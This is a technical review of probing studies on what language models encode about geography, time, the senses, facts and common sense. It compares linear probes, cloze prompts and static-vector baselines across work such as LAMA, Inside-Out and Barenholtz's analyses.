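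Averaging word vectors is a disadvantage for a name like "St. Peter's Basilica", since none of its words refers to Rome. So Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The next table covers the places and people that have such a vector. The column "order within countries" gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude after subtracting each country's average.

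| Source of the vector | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Order within countries | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 109 |
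| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 84 |

Llama-2 clearly beats averaged word vectors, so it encodes place and date in the stricter sense. BERT did not meet that standard for colour. Seeing every part of the name doesn't fully explain Llama-2's advantage, because averaging its own token vectors from before the first layer gives only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude on a slightly larger set of places.

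According to Barenholtz, most of the advantage comes from identifying the right country or century. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and predicting year of death from century alone would give 1.00. Barenholtz argues that richer word associations could be used to identify the country or century, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people of one century share events and vocabulary. Part of the advantage also comes from working out which place or person a name refers to, since the Wikipedia vectors, which start with that information, close most of the gap.

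The argument about centuries is weaker than it looks. Years spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of 29, while these death years have one of over 400, so only about 0.4 per cent of their variance lies within centuries. Even a model with a perfect timeline would get nearly all of its R² from choosing the right century, and choosing the thirteenth century over the twelfth is also a way of ordering people in time. The within-century scores do show that no probe dates people with any precision, since the correlation for Llama-2 is only 0.12.

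For places, the Wikipedia vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. They also had an advantage over the language models, because Barenholtz matched each name to its article and the place names came from Wikipedia.

One of Barenholtz's tests suggests that Llama-2's hidden states contain more local geography than the table implies. Barenholtz removed the part of the hidden states that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe ordered places within countries better than the original, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude instead of 0.35 and 0.23. After Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Apparently, fitting the differences between countries had made the original probe less accurate within them. Barenholtz calls the models' advantage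 within countries modest, which describes the original probe's results better than the new one's.

When each continent was left out of training in turn, every probe on either kind of vector did worse on that continent than guessing the average position. This is a severe test, since a probe trained without the Americas has very few examples far west of Greenwich. When whole periods of history were left out, probes reached an R² of 0.19 on Llama-2 and 0.11 on Pythia, but scored below zero on the static vectors. So the models may have something closer to a timeline than static vectors do, but the evidence is slight. Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding isn't enough to distinguish a map from word associations, not that language models lack maps.

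### Neurons for latitude and for decades

Gurnee and Tegmark offer evidence from interventions, to which comparisons with a static baseline don't apply. They searched Llama-2-7B for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found some whose activity follows a place's location or a work's date. They fixed one of the time neurons at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19…". Changing the value changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

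They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most for each. For one space neuron, all ten passages are about climate, and in seven of them the next token is part of a Köppen climate classification code. This neuron may respond to climate, which varies with latitude, rather than to latitude itself. For the time neuron from the decade experiment, only two of the ten tokens to be predicted are parts of dates, and most of the others are parts of song and album titles. The neurons evidently affect the model's predictions, but the lists don't show that the model uses them as coordinates.

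### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same static-vector baseline to claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported a direction in 25 open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain, such as a knife cutting a finger, from descriptions of fear, sadness and neutral events. On new sentences, the models' AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the best keyword counter. The static vectors were worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the language models could do this in every case.

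Sofroniew and colleagues studied directions for emotions in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. Barenholtz didn't have those stories and tested static vectors on similar ones written by another model. The vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with 8 per cent for uniform guessing. A story about grief uses words that often appear near "grief", so banning the word itself removes little of the signal. Because the stories differed, this result doesn't show how far Claude's hidden states would beat the baseline. Both original studies also report that adding these directions to the hidden states changes the models' behaviour, which static vectors can't explain.

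### Speeches and stars

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector, and did not train a probe. To make a time axis, they chose a few pairs of early and late texts, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added up the differences. They then ranked all the texts by how closely their vectors pointed along this axis. With three pairs of State of the Union addresses, one model's ranking of the speeches from 1988 to 2019 had a Kendall's τ of 0.79 with their true order, meaning it put any two speeches in the right order about nine times in ten. With two pairs of place names, τ was 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude.

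A method can't learn the positions of hundreds of places from two pairs, so the order must already be in the vectors. But Feuerstein and colleagues don't compare these scores with static embeddings, and they accept that changing topics could explain the results for time, since speeches from neighbouring years discuss the same events. When they tried daily news, an axis derived from one period ordered the days within that period but not the days outside it. This result fits changing topics better than a general representation of earlier and later.

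Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested whether positions in the night sky can be read from the hidden states of seven open models. They used 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects such as the Crab Nebula. They put each name into 25 prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to" and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then reduced the hidden states to the eight directions in which they varied most, and predicted each object's position with a linear probe fitted on all the other objects. The probe did well in six of the seven models, with best R² scores of 0.65 to 0.85 and lowest median errors of 12° to 21°. A random guess would typically be 90° off.

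They also tested whether the models' map was flat or round. Astronomers give positions as declination δ and right ascension α, which work like latitude and longitude. On a sphere, an object's position is

x = sin δ, y = cos δ · sin α, z = cos δ · cos α

Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted two sets of star coordinates, one for a flat chart and one for a sphere, to the distances between hidden states. The spherical coordinates contributed a lot, while right ascension (α) as a flat coordinate contributed nothing. A flat chart puts two stars at α = 1° and α = 359° at opposite edges, although they are neighbours in the sky.

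The good scores may depend on grouping, as with countries. When Rigel was the test object, its constellation Orion, its neighbour Betelgeuse and the Orion Nebula were all still in the training data. A hidden state that carried only "Orion" could have placed Rigel fairly well. The prompts make this more likely, since a model given "the closest constellation to Rigel is" should be preparing to output a constellation's name. Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept the kinds of prompt that gave better scores. With prompts about other topics, such as an object's age or temperature, the signal in the top eight directions almost vanished. Leaving whole regions of the sky out of the training data would be a better test, as would comparing the results with static vectors.

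The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose hidden states gave poor predictions. Yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it for coordinates and let it reason first, it located over 70 per cent of the objects to within 1°, so the failed probe did not show that the model lacked the knowledge. The other models that could reason first were similarly accurate, so their answers must draw on something more precise than the rough map in the top eight directions.

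### What a harmonica sounds like

Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, tested sounds much as Ilharco and colleagues had tested pictures. They took 100 kinds of sound from a collection of labelled recordings and trained a probe on 70 of them to match an audio model's vector for a recording with a language model's hidden state for the sound's name. The probe applies a separate linear map to each. They then tested it on recordings of the other 30 kinds and counted how often the right name was among its top three out of 144. Guessing would succeed 2.1 per cent of the time.

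| Source of the word vectors | Audio model trained with labels (PaSST) | Audio model trained without labels (AudioMAE) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 25% | 10% |
| LLaMA-7B | 24% | 9% |
| BERT large | 20% | 8% |
| GloVe, larger corpus | 21% | 7% |
| word2vec | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-2 XL, names shuffled | 2% | 2% |

All the word vectors scored above chance, but GloVe came close to the best language models. With PaSST, the four-point gap between GloVe and GPT-2 XL means little, because each score has a standard error of three points. The choice of audio model affected scores more than the choice of language model, and training with labels explains only part of that. When AudioMAE was trained further on labelled sounds, GPT-2 XL's score rose only from 10 to 13 per cent, and with PANN, another audio model trained on labels, it was 6 per cent. PaSST had an advantage because, unlike the other audio models,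 it was trained to classify sounds partly on the same collection of recordings that Ngo and Kim used for the test.

The probe also identified the right group of similar sounds more easily than the exact sound. With GPT-2 XL and PaSST, in one split of the data, "bass drum" was among the top three names for 91 per cent of bass drum recordings but came first for only 2 per cent. The probe had already learned to match nearby names, such as "drum kit" and "snare drum", with recordings.

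Tests of written answers also suggest that knowledge of sound is patchy. *AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can compare pitch and loudness and reason about sources of sound from text alone. It concluded that the models often can't do what people do without effort. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) found that text-only models consistently struggle with phonology, the sound patterns of speech. It also found that such written tests are a good guide to which models will do well once connected to audio.

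### Hex codes and hertz

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) report a much more favourable result in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of two stimuli from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with human data. This tests the models' output rather than their hidden states, and GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text.

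| Sense | What the model read | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequency in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Level in decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Hex code | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbol | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Name of the flavour | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | Name of the instrument | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The three highest scores are for the three senses whose stimuli were given to the model as numbers. Frequencies and decibels are physical measurements, and a hex code is three base-16 numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A program with no information about sight or hearing could subtract these numbers.

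Each prompt began with three example pairs and their human ratings, which allow a small check of how well such a program would do. For colour, the distance below is the straight-line distance between the two colours' red, green and blue values. For pitch, it is the number of semitones, 12 · log₂(f₁/f₂), where f₁ is the higher frequency.

| Pair in the prompt | Distance from the digits | Human rating |
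|---|---|---|
| #ff5700 and #ff9b00 | 68 | 0.76 |
| #b3ff00 and #00ff61 | 204 | 0.45 |
| #FF0000 and #00b2ff | 402 | 0.02 |
| 349.2 Hz and 277.2 Hz | 4 semitones | 0.74 |
| 587.3 Hz and 987.8 Hz | 9 semitones | 0.46 |
| 415.3 Hz and 987.8 Hz | 15 semitones | 0.20 |
| 74.1 dB and 74.1 dB | 0 dB | 1.00 |
| 74.6 dB and 73.6 dB | 1.0 dB | 0.51 |
| 72.6 dB and 74.1 dB | 1.5 dB | 0.35 |

In each sense, the rating falls as the distance grows. A straight line through the first and last colour pairs predicts 0.46 for the middle one, and people gave 0.45. If similarity in loudness drops by the same factor for every decibel, the rating for the 1.0 dB pair implies 0.36 for the 1.5 dB pair, and people gave 0.35. Nine pairs are too few to show what the program would score on the full data, but they suggest it would come close to the language models. They also show that the prompt's three examples contained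 the rule, so a model only had to continue the pattern.

The distance between notes can't by itself explain one of the pitch results. People hear notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly 12 semitones. The models could have learned from text that doubling a frequency gives the same note an octave higher. That is knowledge about how people hear, though of a kind found in any music textbook.

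The named stimuli are a better test of what the models have learned about the senses from text, and their lower scores are partly due to noise in the human data. For consonants, two halves of the human ratings correlated at only 0.46, so GPT-4's 0.57 is about as high as could be expected. But some names also reveal similarities. The ten flavours include "sugar", "salt-sugar", "acid-sugar" and "quinine-sugar", so a program that counted shared words would find some of the similarities. This is less of a problem with instrument names, and timbre had the lowest score. But the timbre prompt may have misled the models. Its examples rated cello and flute at 0.56 and flute and clarinet at 0.27, with 1 meaning identical, although the original data recorded differences. Unless someone had reversed the scale, the examples gave higher similarity ratings to less similar pairs.

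### Pitch and taste from layer to layer

Singh and Chopra studied this question using the hidden states of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. They used much of the same human data and again gave colours as hex codes and tones in hertz. At each layer, they compared the distances between hidden states with human judgements, using RSA and by rotating a two-dimensional map of one to fit a map of the other. Agreement for pitch rose in the middle layers, where the tones formed a smooth arc, and weakened in later layers. Agreement for taste peaked early and then became erratic. Emotion kept its structure through the later layers better than the other domains did.

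They report no baseline computed from the digits. Any ordered set of numbers would probably produce an arc, so the arc isn't specific to hearing. A simple control would replace "Hz" with "dollars" and check whether the arc remains. Researchers could also subtract the part of the similarity table that numerical distance predicts, then test whether the remainder still matches human hearing, for instance by showing greater similarity between pitches an octave apart.

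The layout of the prompt also explains part of the rise. Singh and Chopra took the hidden state at the last token, and every pitch prompt ends in "Hz". Before the first layer, that token has the same vector whatever the frequency, so the hidden states can't reflect pitch until attention has brought in information from the digits. The taste prompts end with the flavour's name, which may be why taste peaked so early. But the emotion prompts also end with a name, and emotion peaked later, so the layout can't be the whole explanation.

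Taste and emotion at least avoid the problem with numbers. For taste, scores are high for the rotated maps but lower for RSA. Rotation is the more forgiving measure, because even two random maps of ten points will partly match once one is rotated to fit the other. Emotion gives the steadiest result, but static vectors also separate emotions well, and Singh and Chopra don't test how closely those vectors would match the same human ratings.

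## Which facts and everyday properties can be read out?

Unlike latitudes and dates, facts such as who wrote a novel don't lie on a scale, and a probe can't learn whom one king married from the marriages of other kings. The best-known early test of factual knowledge in language models therefore used cloze prompts instead of a probe.

### From a database entry to a sentence with a gap

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) test in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* A database such as Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Dante, born in, Florence). The researchers wrote one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left a gap for the object, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked about 21,000 words, all of them in the vocabulary of every tested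 model, by their probability in the gap. The test covers only objects that are a single token.

The score is the percentage of facts for which the right word comes first, averaged over relations. The next table gives it for the larger version of BERT and for two comparisons. One comparison gives the most common answers in the test data, whatever the subject. The other looks facts up in text. For the Wikidata facts and the births and deaths, it was a program given Wikipedia sentences stating the facts, with generous help in matching names. For the trivia questions, it was a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia.

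| Facts | Number | Most common answers | Looked up in text | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Wikidata, one subject per object and one object per subject | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Wikidata, many subjects share an object | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 19.2 |
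| Trivia questions (SQuAD) | 305 | – | 37.5 | 17.4 |

On the Wikidata facts as a whole, BERT scored 32.3 and the program that had read the relevant sentences scored 33.8. BERT was right three times in four on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, although that category includes only two relations. On many-to-many relations, it scored little more than two points above a baseline that gives the same answers every time.

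The scoring also counted reasonable answers as wrong. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT ranked "dogs" first and the expected "dog" third. For "Birds have ___", it ranked "wings" first, but the database entry was "feathers". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) objects that this kind of ranking accepts only one of many good answers, which makes it least reliable for common sense. The expected word was among BERT's top ten for about 60 per cent of the Wikidata facts.

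### Right answers for other reasons

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences. Later work looked for specific shortcuts.

The template can narrow the possible answers. "Was born in ___" calls for a place or a date, whoever the subject is. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT's top five answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. The template had evidently narrowed the options to cities and the name had narrowed them to Italy, which gives a guess a fair chance of being right. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), Cao and colleagues attribute most of BERT's good performance to templates that happen to favour the answers common in the dataset. They also found that adding worked examples to a prompt helped mainly by showing what type of answer to give.

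Models can also guess some answers from the names in the questions. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites this objection from Poerner and colleagues. For example, LAMA includes questions about the location of the London Jazz Festival and the original language of *Mon oncle Benjamin*. The paper also cites a hypothesis by Dufter and colleagues that BERT's performance resembles a nearest-neighbour search among static embeddings, restricted to answers of the right type. If so, many of the correct answers require only word co-occurrence, which also accounts for much of the geographic information in place names.

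In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Kassner and Schütze found that models barely distinguished "Birds can ___" from "Birds cannot ___", although the right answers differ. An irrelevant word in front of the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", also easily misled the models. These findings weaken the evidence from ordinary cloze prompts. BERT completes "Ravens can ___" with "fly", but if it would also complete "Ravens cannot ___" with "fly", the first answer shows only an association between ravens and flying.

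All these shortcuts inflate the score, but clumsy prompt wording lowers it, so Petroni and colleagues described their results as a lower bound on a model's knowledge. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Obama is a ___ by profession", which a model may complete less accurately than "Obama worked as a ___". Researchers therefore looked for better prompts, first by collecting alternative wordings and then by having a program write them.

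Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further with OptiPrompt, which replaces the template's words with trainable vectors and adjusts them on a separate set of facts until the model answers as many correctly as possible. It predicted another 6.4 per cent of the facts in LAMA. But a trainable prompt, much like a probe, can learn the answers itself. If many people in the training facts were born in London, the vectors can push the model towards "London" for everyone. On the Wikidata facts as a whole, always giving the most common answers scores 22.0, so a tuned prompt could gain a good deal this way. Control experiments by Zhong and colleagues showed that prompt-search methods, including their own, do exploit such regularities, so a tuned prompt's score is not a lower bound on the model's knowledge.

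Using many ordinary wordings avoids that problem because nothing is trained. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested a range of models this way and concluded that they hold more facts than even the best single template reveals.

### How reading differs from asking

A cloze prompt tests a model's output, while a probe can read its intermediate states, and for quantities the results can differ greatly. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states to estimate economic statistics. With a few dozen labelled examples, their estimates were often more accurate than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics, in language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The labels may explain part of this advantage because they show the units and the usual range, but it remained when the researchers transferred a linear model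 to a statistic for which it had no labels.

For facts that don't lie on a scale, researchers usually give the language model a question with a possible answer and train the probe to classify the answer as right or wrong. This tests recognition, like a multiple-choice exam, whereas a cloze prompt tests recall. A model may do much better at one than the other, so comparing the two methods fairly requires a definition of knowledge that covers both.

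Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose one. Collect many plausible answers to a question, some correct and some incorrect, and give each a score. Then form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer:

K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score / all pairs

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or the probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may use hidden states, and the one used here is the output of a linear probe. The model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

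For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
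| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of producing them, "Volvo" ranks above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so its K is 1. It gives neither correct answer a probability above one half, but this doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order.

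The example is less impressive than it looks because the question and both correct answers contain the word "Volvo". A program that counted shared words would also score 8/8. Questions about authors and spouses contain fewer such clues.

### The size of the gap

The full study used about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because they are hard to guess and have one clear answer. They tested Gemma 2, a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model, each with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model produced 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and a manual check found its judgements over 99 per cent accurate.

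The probe gave a higher K than any external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. The average relative advantage was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The probability of "True" was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was correct. Yet for 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as perfect knowledge that the model fails to express. The answer's correctness is decodable, but the model doesn't use that information when writing an answer.

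The practical benefit was much smaller than 40 per cent. Using the probe to pick one of the 1,000 answers gave an average accuracy of 23.7 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the model's usual answer. The 1,000 answers included a correct one for 44.3 per cent of the questions, but the probe failed to select it for almost half of those questions.

### Does the probe's training explain the gap?

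The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues took both the correct and incorrect training answers from the model's own output, mostly for questions it could answer. The correct example was the model's usual answer, and the incorrect one was sampled with more randomness. They avoided invented incorrect answers because the model would assign those low probability, and the probe could learn to detect improbable answers instead of wrong ones. They did not test whether training the probe in other ways would change the result.

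The probe may still have favored probable answers, since a model's usual answer is more probable than a random sample. But that preference would have hurt its performance in the most striking cases, where the correct answer was so improbable that the model never produced it. The probe may also have learned to prefer well-formed names, which could have helped because highly random sampling can produce odd or garbled names, while the correct answers that the researchers added came from a clean database. To test this, researchers could train a probe on pairs of equally well-formed names, or train a classifier that uses only the text of the question and answer.

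In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked models to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. But a linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data.

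However, the researchers could recover most of this without a probe. Just before it answers, the model computes a score for YES and a score for NO, and the YES score minus the NO score is the *margin*. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 6, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 4. All four are above zero, so the model answers YES every time, but the valid conclusions have the higher margins, so a threshold of 4.5 separates them from the invalid ones. In Villuri and colleagues' data, the small model's margin had an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold from zero to a value they set using other forms of argument raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

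| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of written answer | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The largest model gave worse written answers than the middle-sized one, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The small model also had trouble with negation, as BERT did. It still mostly answered YES when the researchers negated the question, which reversed every correct answer.

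These results are a good reason to distrust claims based on comparing a probe only with written answers, but they don't explain the gap in factual knowledge. A badly placed threshold raises or lowers the scores of all answers together, so it can't change their order, and K depends only on that order. Gekhman and colleagues had also already compared the probe with the probability of "True", which plays the same role as the margin. The relevant comparison is therefore between the last two columns of the table, where the probe leads by 0.08 for the smallest model and 0.01 for the largest.

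The lead may have been so much larger for facts because the logic task was easy for the larger models. Villuri and colleagues also asked the small model where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On longer paths, both were close to chance. So a probe may have the largest lead when a model has partial knowledge, as it probably usually does of obscure books and marriages. Another possible reason is rounding. In the Volvo example, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" have the same probability of "True", and K counts a tie as a failure. A margin between "True" and "False" might separate them.

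A probe can also pick up surface features of an answer instead of its correctness. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than hidden states did (an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model, under the strict definition of correctness). Wrong answers were often fragments, which made them easy to recognize from the text alone. Even in the YES-or-NO task, part of the signal was the conclusion's plausibility, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the model had seen the conclusion without the premises.

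*Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes a different control for probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. It trains one probe on that model's hidden states and another on a different model's. If both predict equally well, they could be detecting something that isn't specific to either model, such as the difficulty of the question. This comparison can mislead because models tend to succeed on the same questions. A probe on Llama's states can predict Qwen's success by detecting whether Llama would succeed, which can hide any information about Qwen's success that is found only in Qwen's states.

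### Hidden knowledge or the wrong question?

Researchers might also close the gap by asking in a better way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models using only their answers, so they could include GPT-5 and Gemini 3, whose hidden states are not public. These models also train on images. The researchers asked about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in several ways.

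To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They call a fact *encoded* if the model usually succeeds in at least one of these two tasks, so the term describes the model's output, not its hidden states. A model *knows* the fact if it usually answers four short questions correctly without the article. Two ask for the object, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two ask for the subject, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

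GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. When the models could reason before answering, they failed to recall 11 or 12 per cent. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions, since a model counts as having encoded a fact with one success out of two, but as knowing it only with four out of four. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of the facts it had encoded in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Gekhman and colleagues found the same difference between checking and producing an answer, but here it appears without a probe.

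No study has yet applied both methods to the same facts. It would be useful to take the questions that Gemma never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts and give the model a relevant paragraph that stops just before the answer. If Gemma then produced the answer, it would have had the knowledge but been unable to retrieve it from the original question alone. If it did not, either the probe would have found knowledge that a change of context can't bring out, or the probe would have been relying on a shortcut.

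### Boats, bears and cherries

Common sense is harder to test than facts about books and marriages, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. For *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) collected over 200,000 human judgements on three kinds of link. These connect objects with properties (a boat needs fuel), objects with affordances, which are the actions people can perform on them (you can drive a boat), and affordances with properties (if you can drive something, it probably needs fuel).

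Forbes and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the links between objects, their properties and their affordances (what people can do with them) from static embeddings such as GloVe and from the representations of ELMo and BERT. The models failed mainly on the link between affordances and properties. The researchers conclude that the models learn only associations that people have explicitly written down. Texts mention driving boats and fuelling boats, but hardly any text says that things you can drive tend to need fuel. A person can infer this from the other two links, but the classifiers could not do so reliably from the vectors.

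As with any failed probe, the models may still have contained the information. Probing single words can miss such information, because a hidden state for "drive" may support an inference about fuel only when the model reads a sentence that requires that inference.

*Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir et al., 2020) used cloze prompts to test whether models capture what people take for granted about everyday concepts, such as that bears have fur. The prompts combined properties that people had listed for a concept, as in "A ___ has fur, is big, and has claws", and models were very good at naming the concept. Because several clues point to one answer, a model can succeed by combining weak associations.

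In *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, Hagström and Johansson (2022) used the same collection of properties in the opposite direction, giving the model a concept and asking for its visible properties, for example that a cherry has a stalk. Thirty people had listed properties for each of 541 objects, and 17 had mentioned the stalk. Since a concept has several right answers, they scored models by average precision, which is higher when all the right answers rank near the top. This avoids the unfairness of LAMA's scoring for common sense. If the right answers are ranked first and third, the score is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83.

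All the models, text-only and multimodal, scored higher on properties that more people had mentioned. But every model's score varied greatly between the eight templates, so Hagström and Johansson questioned what a cloze task measures. They found no clear difference between multimodal models and text-only ones trained on image captions, although the multimodal models may have scored lower because they received no images during the test.

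These experiments used models about the size of BERT, so their scores are a poor guide to 2026 models. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the share of facts that the Gemma 3 models had not encoded fell from 85 per cent at one billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Knowledge of everyday objects may have grown in the same way. It would be more interesting to test whether larger models can now connect driving with fuel for an object that nobody has written about, since more text alone would not supply that association.

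### What each method misses

Asking a model a question can miss knowledge it has because of the wording, the direction of the question or a threshold that makes the model answer YES to everything. A correct answer can also come from cues in the template or the name rather than from knowledge. Combining several wordings, reversed questions and multiple-choice options reduces these errors without requiring access to the model's hidden states.

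Probing hidden states doesn't require the model to produce an answer, but the researcher has to supply a candidate. If a probe classifies "Volvo Buses" as correct, that doesn't show that the model could have generated it. Probes also score answers highly for being plausible or well formed unless the researcher controls for this. To support a claim of hidden knowledge, a probe needs to outperform both the best output score and a classifier given only the text, because outperforming the model's written answer is too easy.

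Both methods leave out the training data. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check their conclusions against the data a model was trained on. If a model never names a book's author, it may have stored the name and failed to retrieve it, or the book may not have been in its training data. Petroni and colleagues made a small check of this kind and found that BERT did better on facts whose object appeared often in its training text, but not on facts whose subject did. That pattern fits a model that guesses common answers better than it fits one that remembers more about famous people. Gemini 3 Pro seems closer to the second kind of model, since it directly recalled 85 per cent of the encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63 per cent of those from the least visited.

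## Do models represent how described things change?

Li and colleagues tested whether BART and T5 represent changes described in a text, such as when the contents of a chest change from one sentence of a story to the next. Most later work on the question builds on their study.

### Information states

Li and colleagues take their definitions from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats a sentence's meaning as the change it makes to what a listener knows. A *situation* is a complete description of how things are. An *information state* is the set of all situations that fit the text so far.

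Suppose a story involves a chest, a key and an apple. The key is either in the chest or not, and the apple is in the chest, somewhere else or eaten, which gives six situations. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" leaves two, which differ only in whether someone has eaten the apple. A proposition is true if it holds in every remaining situation, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown.

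| Proposition | Before the story | After "The only thing in the chest is an old key" | After "You pick up the key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chest contains the key | unknown | true | false |
| The chest contains the apple | unknown | false | false |
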